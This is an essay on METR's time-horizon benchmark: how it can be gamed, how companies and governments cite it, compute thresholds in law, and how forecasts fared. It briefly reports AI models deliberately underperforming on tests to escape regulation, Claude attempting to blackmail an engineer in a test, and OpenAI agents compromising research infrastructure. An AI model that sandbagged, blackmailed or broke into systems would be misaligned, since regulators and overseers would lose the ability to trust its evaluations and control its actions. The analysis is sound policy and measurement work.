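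The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argued in December 2025 that a developer could easily have made or bought training tasks similar to those METR used to measure time horizons. The best models' horizons that year were mostly between one and four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Most came from hacking contests and machine-learning engineering, and descriptions of them were public. The post noted that companies already had other reasons to train for these skills, and that OpenAI had openly targeted them in its Codex coding models, but it did not accuse any company of training for them to improve its place on METR's chart.

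Going from one hour to four is two doublings, so the suite had about seven tasks per doubling in that range. If they were evenly spaced, each additional task a model solved would lengthen its time horizon by roughly 10%, and solving only seven more would roughly double it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, but its time horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks that took two to four hours, most of which were hacking contests. The post speculates that Anthropic avoided training the model to hack. If so, a safety precaution would have made the model look less capable overall.

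The post also suggested that METR's S-shaped success curve produces an exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that many other curves fit the results and give the same trend. That reply answers the statistical objection well, but it does not rule out training on similar tasks. METR's larger January 2026 task suite reduced the dependence on those 14 tasks but did not remove the incentive to train on similar ones.

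### Warnings that advertise

A company that reports a dangerous ability also tells customers that its model is powerful. OpenAI faced suspicion that its warnings were marketing in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs, and withheld the full version because people might use it for disinformation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's launch to this episode, calling it "right out of OpenAI's early playbook".

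The Mythos Preview announcement served as both a safety warning and a product announcement. In it, Anthropic warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security, and also listed the price participants would pay after their free credits ran out ($25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens). Anthropic said in the system card that it had restricted the model voluntarily, since its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to. The restriction meant giving up sales to everyone else, at least for a time, which a company interested only in publicity would be less likely to do.

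In September 2026 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender criticised a series of such announcements, beginning with Mythos. They argue in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* that companies describe their software in human terms to make it seem like an early form of general intelligence, and that journalists repeat this language. They think phrases such as "rogue model" shift responsibility from the company to its product. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, for example, they want people to ask about the security failures that allowed it.

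The opposing view is that companies have a duty to disclose dangerous abilities, even when disclosure brings them attention. Software developers cannot repair flaws they do not know about. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A rule that discouraged companies from publishing such findings because they sound impressive would leave the public less informed.

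Both positions can be right, since a company's motive does not determine whether its claim is true. Outside tests are more useful for checking the claim. Epoch AI combined the public hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. It concluded that the model was a major advance in turning known weaknesses into working attacks.

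The evidence for a leap in finding flaws was weaker, although Anthropic's announcement gave most prominence to the thousands of flaws Mythos Preview had found. Twenty-one organisations using the model reported 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average, but they had also started spending far more on the search. In curl, a widely used program that people and other AI tools had already examined closely, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks.

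Epoch AI also reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent has to navigate a simulated network on its own and complete a whole attack. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received succeeded in three of ten attempts on a network called Cooling Tower, where every other model failed all ten. Anthropic's system card cautions that the simulated networks in its outside tests lacked many features of real ones, such as defensive tools. This limits what such results imply about attacks on well-defended companies, but it does not mean that the ability was invented for marketing.

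### What US advertising law asks

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the commission's long-standing policy, advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, and if they say tests support the claim, they must have those tests. Leaving out a condition can also be deceptive if the omission would mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects the decision to buy. Competitors can sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act.

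The commission has applied these rules to numerical claims about AI. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission, Workado had built the tool for academic writing, and independent tests found it 53% accurate on general text. Workado had, in effect, left out a caveat about the kind of text its figure covered.

The commission's published cases have concerned products like this one, and none has decided whether a leading developer's benchmark score was deceptive. The closest precedent for Maverick's arena ranking is a 1965 Supreme Court decision upholding the commission's case against a television advertisement that claimed to show shaving cream softening sandpaper but actually used sand on a sheet of plexiglass. The advertisement had presented a test of one thing as a test of another. Meta could answer that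 it had disclosed the use of an experimental version, so a case would probably depend on whether ordinary readers understood that they could not get that version.

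## Use by governments and legislators

Officials have less to gain from an impressive score than a company selling a model does, but they have their own reasons to rely on numbers. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that quantification appeals most to institutions whose judgment other people distrust. He described it as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Officials with secure authority can simply decide, but those who expect opponents to challenge them need a method that seems impartial.

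His best-known example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. Under a 1936 law, the federal government could take part in a flood-control project only if the benefits exceeded the costs. Railways, electric companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's estimates, and the Corps responded with ever more detailed rules for pricing the effects of a dam. France's state engineers calculated costs and benefits too, but their elite training and secure positions let them use more discretion.

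Officials depend on AI companies for much of what they know about the newest models, and experts disagree about how dangerous those models are. An official who offers a personal judgment can expect some critics to call it hype and others to call it complacency, so a number from an outside evaluator is easier to defend. Esposito and Zhang call the benchmark score "a governance instrument" because it lets people compare and contest claims about AI capability.

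But the Corps used its numbers to decide which projects could go ahead, whereas governments mostly use time horizons to describe progress. None of the official documents discussed below attaches a consequence to a particular horizon. Officials may also use test results because they are available, while studies of how AI affects real workplaces or crime take much longer. Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre worry that this leads to "disproportionate trust" in benchmarks.

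### The trend in official reports

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is an evidence review that governments requested at a 2023 summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it needs a description of AI progress that governments with very different policies can all accept.

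The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists among its key developments that AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The half-hour figure is an 80% horizon, so "reliably" here means failing one task in five. The report later warns that an 80% success rate is probably lower than many professions would need before letting AI work alone. It also says that the "complexity" of the tasks doubles every seven months, but METR measures their length, and complexity has no unit in which to measure a doubling.

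Bengio and colleagues are much more careful in the chapter on capabilities. They explain that the best systems succeed half the time on software tasks of just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. They add that the tasks are well specified and lack real-world complications such as incomplete information. They forecast tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 if the trend continues. The arithmetic is sound, since half an hour at the end of 2025, doubled every seven months, becomes more than five hours by the end of 2027 and 64 hours, or eight working days, by January 2030.

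The press release gave a different figure from the summary. According to the version carried by the Australian news agency AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, AI can complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". The two figures can both be right, since the release's fits a 50% success rate and the summary's fits an 80% rate. But without the rates, a minister who read the release and an adviser who read the summary would have figures that differ by a factor of at least four. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* kept the condition that progress continues and limited the claim to "certain software engineering tasks", but gave no success rate when describing the trend.

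The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar slip in a summary at the start of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI writes that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". As it explains later, the doubling refers to the length of hacking tasks that models could complete half the time, not to their success rate, which could not double from 60%, for example. AISI based the task lengths on experts' estimates, treated eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress could be faster, and told readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

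AISI soon replaced the eight-month figure. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute's estimate in February 2026 was that models had needed only 4.7 months, on average, for each doubling in the length of the hacking tasks they could manage, counting from late 2024. Over two years, that rate multiplies the length by about 34, compared with eight at the earlier rate. Some of the change may come from starting the trend at a later date, which also has a large effect on METR's estimates. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster one.

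This update is the most careful of the official texts. AISI gives a worked example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's test set-up, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble AISI's own and the model uses no more than 2.5 million tokens on each. AISI also discloses that only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and that it timed people on little more than a third of the suite. To check whether the trend depends on any single model, AISI left models out one at a time, and the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

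Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. With it, officials can compare models over time, but the horizon understates what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model. On its simulated company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks the models would do even better with more.

AISI tracks this trend to help governments prepare, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. AISI made its figure for this purpose, whereas an investor who uses METR's chart is repurposing it. AISI notes that METR's data give a similar doubling time for software tasks, 4.2 months. The agreement is useful because the tasks differ, but AISI borrowed METR's method, so an error in it could affect both results.

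### A safety trend as an economic indicator

*The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the White House's annual economic report, compares measures of AI progress to housing starts, the count of new homes that market analysts watch for signs of where the economy is heading. It cites METR's trend, in which the length of tasks AI can complete has been "doubling every 7 months for the past 6 years", and concludes that AI is getting better at managing large projects on its own.

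That sentence mentions neither software nor the success rate. The title of the accompanying chart includes both, and its axis shows that the hours are those of a human engineer. The wording first appeared in January, in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). When the trade publication AI News covered that paper, it repeated the sentence without the conditions in the chart's title. People who shared METR's original chart also often left out caveats, which in that case were in the text.

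The White House economists kept one of METR's warnings, that agents cannot carry out substantial projects alone or fully replace even a remote executive assistant. METR wrote this in March 2025, when the best model's horizon was about an hour. The economists applied it to "the best current AI agents" in April 2026, beside a chart that gave the newest model a horizon of nearly five hours. The warning may still have been true, but they needed newer evidence for it. Their seven-month doubling time was also out of date, because METR had published estimates of faster doubling for recent models in January 2026.

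The economists' analysis excludes AI that could do every human task. METR tracks the trend partly to warn people before such systems arrive.

| Caveat | White House | Bengio and colleagues, key developments | Bengio and colleagues, capabilities chapter | AISI, cyber update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours are human hours | In the chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Success rate | In the chart | No ("reliably") | Yes, 50% and 80% | Yes, 80% |
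| Kind of task | In the chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-contained tasks that a program scores | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Timed people had little context | No | No | No | No |
| Wide uncertainty for single models | No | No | No | Yes |
| Forecast needs the trend to continue | Gives no dated forecast | Gives no dated forecast | Yes | Yes |

Officials kept more caveats than most investors and journalists did, but mainly in detailed chapters and chart labels. They kept fewer in the summaries, which busy readers are more likely to see and repeat.

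### How the trend reaches politicians

Many politicians learn about research findings through advocacy groups and explainers. *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI*, a brief from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, presents METR's result under the heading "AI Autonomy is Doubling Fast". The text explains that the measure is the time skilled humans need to complete the tasks, but "autonomy" suggests independence from human control, which METR did not measure.

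In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than its latest point. This is good but incomplete advice. The slope is the more reliable part of METR's results, but officials still have to choose which slope to use, since Fox describes a doubling time of about seven months over the whole period and about three and a half months since 2024. A government that wants to know whether a model is already dangerous also needs the model's current capability level, however uncertain it is.

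In hearings, stories may work better than doubling times. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes a 2025 House hearing on competition with China at which one member played a clip from *The Matrix* and another asked about a test in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. One possible reason, based on Porter's argument, is that voters give elected politicians an authority that appointed officials lack, so politicians may feel less need for a number. One hearing is very weak evidence, and it cannot show whether speeches omit more caveats than written reports do.

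METR's trend, published in March 2025, also reached the White House indirectly, through the scenario *AI 2027*. The scenario came out that April and describes AI overtaking human researchers within a few years. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a sceptical essay on a research forum, describes METR's measure as the main input to the scenario's timelines forecast. In May, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*.

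METR's result therefore took about two months to influence something the vice-president read. But *AI 2027* is a story, and its supporting material explains how it uses METR's data. Vance may never have seen the 50% success rate or learned that the tasks were mostly software tasks. There is also no evidence that the trend changed a decision. When Douthat asked whether the United States might need to pause AI development, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

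*The “Length” of “Horizons”* also argues against basing policy on measures like METR's. Evaluators can automatically score only problems whose solutions they know how to recognise, and these tend to be easier than making a scientific discovery, for example. Developers can also train models on anything they can score. Tests may therefore favour the skills AI already has and overstate how close it is to the abilities that worry governments.

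One commenter on the essay compared METR's trend to scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's size and its performance. Scaling laws have predicted progress well even though nobody derived them from first principles. Both sides can be right, since the trend can give a government good reason to expect rapid progress and still be a poor guide to when a particular danger will arrive.

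### How many months behind?

Officials who worry about Chinese or open-weight models often ask how far these models trail the best American ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it without the developer's supervision. If the gap is short, governments have little time to prepare before a dangerous ability in a restricted model becomes available to everyone.

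AISI measured the time between the release of a leading closed model and the release of the first open model to match it. The gap was about four months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of general benchmarks, and up to eight months on METR's tasks. AISI suggests the gap may be larger on METR's tasks because developers of open models train harder for well-known benchmarks, or because their models are worse at long, multi-step tasks.

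In the report's summary, AISI gives only the range, "between four and eight months". A later chapter explains that each end comes from a different test. The summary also describes the gap as having narrowed over two years, but according to the later chapter it narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, and its estimated size has since varied with the evaluation. AISI does not predict how the gap will change. That depends partly on how much computing and data frontier models need, and on whether developers keep releasing their models openly.

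A government worried about cyberattacks should give more weight to the longer estimate, because METR's tasks include hacking, while a company choosing a cheap chatbot may care more about the shorter one. Both estimates compare only released models, so they exclude any lead AI companies have in unreleased models.

The calculation can also make the gap look too short. Some closed models have no open rival yet, and AISI marks these separately on its chart. If an analyst averages only the models that already have a rival, the average leaves out those that are taking longest to match.

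The same delay in months can also mean a larger gap in ability if progress speeds up. If time horizons double every seven months, a model seven months behind has half the leader's horizon. If they double every 3.6 months, it has about a quarter.

US officials have used less precise estimates. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that China was perhaps three to six months behind. The White House later explained that he meant AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Sacks was arguing against tight limits on American chip exports because he thought China would soon catch up and take the market. Supporters of strict controls can use the same estimate to argue that the US lead is too small to risk selling China anything that would help it catch up.

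The White House economists cite a Microsoft report that puts Israel, the last of seven countries with a model in the world's top 200, 11 months behind the United States. They use this figure to show that the gap between countries is fairly small, but they do not name the test behind it. The figure compares the two countries' best models and is not a measure of open-weight models, so it should not be compared with AISI's estimates.

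### Numbers fixed in law

The legally binding thresholds for AI companies measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, instead of capability. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if this total exceeds 10^25. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

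President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the models were trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Policymakers presented these thresholds as starting points. EU legislators wrote in the Act's preamble that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. Biden's order used 10^26 only until the Commerce Department could define better technical conditions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute limits as a first filter for picking out models that deserve closer examination, but recommends against using compute alone to determine which safeguards a developer needs.

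President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but its 10^26 threshold remained in use. Biden's officials had put it into a rule on exporting model weights that same month, which the Trump administration abandoned in May. California then used the threshold to define a frontier model in the safety law it passed in September. A temporary proxy can become a lasting rule without anyone showing that it was the right one, because legislators who copy an existing number can point to precedent and companies already know how to check whether they exceed it. Anyone who proposes a new number has to defend it, and companies it would newly cover have a reason to object.

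A fixed compute threshold that once covered only a handful of exceptional models gradually covers more ordinary ones. Bengio and colleagues report that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and that the largest have probably passed 10^26 operations. At that rate, the leading models take less than a year and a half to go from the EU's threshold to the American one.

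The compute threshold can also miss capable models. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. Over two years, that is a factor of 4 to 36, so a developer could match a model that once needed 10^25 operations while staying well below the threshold. Developers also improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer, which does not add to their training compute. Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed limits to work.

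Defenders of compute thresholds argue that law needs a clear threshold. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, so it knows in advance which duties will apply. A capability test comes later, and its result depends on the tasks, the tools and the number of tokens the evaluator allows. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from more than 14 hours to about 12. A law with a threshold of 13 hours would have covered the model in February and exempted it in March, although the model had not changed.

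A legal threshold would also reverse companies' marketing incentives. A company that would take on new duties if its model scored high has a reason to want a low score, and Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can make a model deliberately underperform on a test. Training compute is harder to disguise, at least when a regulator can inspect the developer's records. Porter's argument fits well here, because an official who applies a published limit does not have to defend a personal view of how dangerous one company's product is.

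The EU tried to combine a clear threshold with room for judgment. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, including benchmark results. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. This flexibility allows some of the disputes that a fixed threshold would avoid, and Eriksson and colleagues warn that the benchmarks available for such decisions are far from standardised.

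California's legislators required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Only the legislature can change the number in that definition.

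## Whether decisions based on the figures turned out well

Suppose a software company decided in 2025 to hire fewer programmers because METR had found that AI's time horizon was doubling every seven months. The decision would have turned out well only if the trend continued and longer horizons meant that AI could do more of the company's work. METR's figure would have affected the outcome only if the company would otherwise have hired differently. There is good evidence about the trend, some about whether longer horizons mean AI can do more useful work, and very little about whether the figure changed anyone's decisions.

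### The trend since March 2025

In March 2025 the best model on METR's chart was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of 59 minutes. The table projects that horizon forward from the model's release in February, assuming it doubles every seven months, the rate Kwa and colleagues reported, and compares the result with METR's later measurements.

| Date | Horizon at one doubling every seven months | METR's measurement |
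|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4 hours 49 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 3 hours | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| April 2026 | 3.7 hours | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos) |
| November 2026 | 8 hours | About a working week, on new tasks |

By November 2026 the extrapolation was too low by a factor of about five. The fast end of the paper's confidence interval, a doubling every 166 days, gives only 14 hours for that date. Even the 143-day doubling time that the paper reported for models from 2024 gives 22 hours. The interval accounted for noise in the data but not for a change in the rate itself.

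In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa judged that the paper had done well on the most important numbers, the long-run slope and a date of 2030 for month-long tasks. But he also estimated that horizons had already grown about sixfold in nine months, whereas a seven-month doubling time implies growth of 2.4 times. Even at that slower rate, the November 2026 horizon would reach a working month by early 2028, before the paper's range of dates begins.

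Some people who followed the chart closely also expected too little. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only about two and a quarter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, compared with 210 historically, and called progress somewhat faster than before, but not much. The post's subtitle on Redwood Research's blog was "AGI before 2029 now seems substantially less likely". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Six months later, METR measured a horizon well above eight hours. Nobody can score a forecast about 2029 yet, but the slow progress he had cited did not last.

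The podcast host Rob Wiblin was finishing an episode on why experts expected AGI later than before when Claude Opus 4.5 came out and opinion reversed. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he says the episode may be "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

In early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a sizable share of companies' computing power. METR's November rate was still about tenfold a year, so any slowdown would have to come in 2027.

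In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found the same tendency among forecasters in general. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on past questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

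His scoring does not compare people who used METR's chart with people who ignored it, but it does suggest that ignoring the chart did not prevent errors. A reader who believed the seven-month doubling trend and knew none of the seven caveats would have expected more progress than many forecasters did, but still too little on METR's own tasks. Sequoia Capital's date of 2028 for day-long tasks was also too late by this measure, if it meant succeeding half the time.

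### AI 2027 and the shape of the curve

The scenario *AI 2027* also extended METR's trend, but with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Small changes in that assumption have large effects. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take:

T = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Increasing the time horizon from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 11 doublings. If the first doubling takes seven months and the doubling time stays constant, this takes 77 months. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, it takes 48 months, and if each is 10% longer, it takes 130. Whenever doubling times shrink by a fixed percentage, the total time has a limit at which the projected horizon becomes infinite. With 10% shrinkage, that limit is 70 months.

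The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, included a parameter of this kind in its later forecasting model. Kwa varied only that parameter and got dates from 2028 to 2050 for the first fully automated programmer. He thinks there is a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, since an AGI would have no upper limit on task length, but he says there is little data on how fast.

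*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* used results up to late 2025 to try to determine statistically whether the growth in time horizons was exponential or accelerating beyond that. On METR's 50% horizons, the two curves received nearly equal weights, 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the accelerating one. The essay also proposed a different measure, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. This measure doubled every 1.9 months, and using it moved the projected date for month-long tasks from November 2030 to December 2026.

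The earlier date is less impressive than it sounds. Extending METR's human results to month-long tasks, as the essay does, gives a human success rate of only about 3%. METR puts little weight on its human success rates because the way it paid participants did not encourage them to persist with long tasks. A model with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling would complete about 22% of month-long tasks, so it would easily beat the human rate while still failing most of the time.

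The 80% horizon gives a sharper test of *AI 2027*. In August 2025 a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario's accelerating curve showed a four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. The commenter doubted that any model would close the gap in time, and none on METR's chart did. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour. Over the same months the 50% horizon rose far above the seven-month trend. A forecaster could therefore have underestimated the 50% horizon while overestimating the 80% horizon.

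The *AI 2027* scenario may have underestimated the speed of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz calls this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. If so, research sped up early even though reliable task lengths had fallen behind the scenario, and the two are less closely linked than the scenario assumed.

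The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 then moved its forecasts sharply earlier. All the authors now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Even the best-known users of the time-horizon trend had therefore come to rely more on another kind of measurement.

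### Code that passes and code that people can use

METR has twice checked how often work that passes automatic tests would also satisfy the people who need it. In August 2025 it reported testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests about 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed passing code as a maintainer would, and found none ready to merge. The code typically lacked adequate tests or documentation, or broke the project's style rules. They estimated that fixing it would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task.

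In a study METR reported in March 2026, maintainers reviewed AI-written code that had passed the automatic tests in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and said they would have rejected roughly half of it. The agents could not revise their code in response to comments, as a human contributor would, so this result understates what they could do with a reviewer's help.

These comparisons support the caveat that a program scores METR's tasks, but the code may still be useful. Spending 25 minutes repairing it may be much quicker than writing it from scratch, if reviewing it doesn't use up the time saved. Kwa adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. An agent that needs half as many corrections may fail in more complicated ways, so each correction takes longer. He says some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

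### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

In 2026 AI companies began to publish reports on how their agents perform on tasks assigned by their own researchers. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a second report with the same title in November. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention.

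The November report gives the share that agents completed without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the rise cannot be attributed to better models alone. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models. TechRadar's summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says agents "fail 75%" of the coding tasks, but they may have succeeded at some of those after a researcher stepped in.

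Drawing METR's success curve through the middle of OpenAI's two bands gives a rough internal 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, which is between METR's old and new rates. But the October horizon is only about one-eighteenth of a working week. The 80% horizon on the same curves barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. Two bands are weak evidence, especially for tasks much shorter than those in either band, but the pattern resembles METR's own results, in which the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has widened.

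In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) made a more detailed comparison. He used the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate their METR horizons at 80% success, then divided these estimates by the 80% horizons on tasks inside the companies. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. The Google figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October 2026 on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page.

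Naam also compared the companies' data with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model from any developer on 1 September. This gave ratios of 133 and 177, which imply internal horizons of 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The matched ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer, because the larger ones compare one company's daily work with what may be another company's model.

Even the matched ratios could be too high, for two reasons. METR's times are for newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on its own repairs. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume an experienced employee, converting them to METR's scale would cut the ratio from 33 to between 2 and 7. OpenAI's figures also count any task that needed human help as a failure.

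Impossible requests also affect the measured horizon, an objection Naam answers in an addendum. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a curve like October's, that alone would make the 80% horizon appear to be just over a third of its true length.

Other differences could make the ratios too low. Researchers probably give agents tasks they expect the agents to handle, which raises the success rate. OpenAI's September analysis excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and some of those may have been failures. An AI classifier may also accept code that a maintainer would reject. The benchmark figures could be too high or too low, because Naam had to convert them from another index in a range where METR has few tasks.

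Naam concludes that the charts are wrong. His comparison is stronger evidence against *AI 2027*, which applied the trend to AI research, than against METR's chart, which covers only tidy tasks. But even a two- to sevenfold error would be expensive for a company that used the chart to judge how much work it could hand over unsupervised.

Agents can also be valuable long before they can work alone for days. EconoTimes reports that, in answer to a hypothetical survey question, OpenAI's median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. That is the opinion of people who build the product, but they also used it heavily. In October, the median researcher's agents used computing worth $2,400 a day at list prices.

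Figures on how often people delegate tasks to AI agents are easier to find than figures on how often the agents succeed. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had delegated a task that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated the task lengths, and the sample covered only users who had let OpenAI train on their requests. The statistic shows that people were willing to try delegating such tasks, but not how many of the tasks the agent finished.

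### Who decided differently

Many people say that METR's figures changed what they believe. Far fewer have documented a choice that changed as a result.

| Change | Capability evidence cited | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wiblin became more cautious about using the chart to predict automated AI research | METR's chart | Own recollection |
| Greenblatt and Cotra revised their forecasts | METR's time horizons | Written at the time, but about beliefs |
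| Yoshua Bengio and Bernie Sanders advocated a slowdown | METR's chart | Assertion by other people |
| Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking tests and real flaws | Company's statement at the time |
| OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model | Preliminary evidence of hacking ability | Company's account a month later, with usage data |

Wiblin admits that he offered the chart in past episodes as evidence that AI would soon take over AI research. He now stresses that programming is only one part of that research, and a shrinking part of the staff's work. Cotra published both her forecasts and her correction, so anyone can compare them. The figure influenced both people's thinking, but making a forecast commits a person to very little.

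Fithian and Nguyen write that METR's chart helped spur advocacy for slowing AI development, including by Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Sanders, a US senator. They present no evidence about what either man would have done without it. Both had other reasons for concern, and people who already want a slowdown have an obvious reason to cite a chart that shows a steep rise.

OpenAI's decision to restrict its Astra model is the best documented. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy that links safeguards to measured dangers, already defined a "critical" level of hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined Astra to research environments with higher security because preliminary evidence suggested the model might have reached that level. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The computing allocated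 to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

In that case, a rule came first, then a finding, then an action with a measurable effect. The decision seems to have worked if OpenAI's aim was to keep a dangerous model in a safer place, but it did little to slow AI research overall, because researchers moved to other models. OpenAI is the only source for this account. It had already imposed other restrictions in July because its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the capability evidence from that of a general tightening of security.

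Both companies used evidence about hacking to decide how to handle a model that might be good at hacking, which is what safety evaluators intend. METR has the same goal for its own work, and wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of research "will feed directly into company risk management and government risk tracking". This statement of plans does not establish that any company or government has acted on a time horizon.

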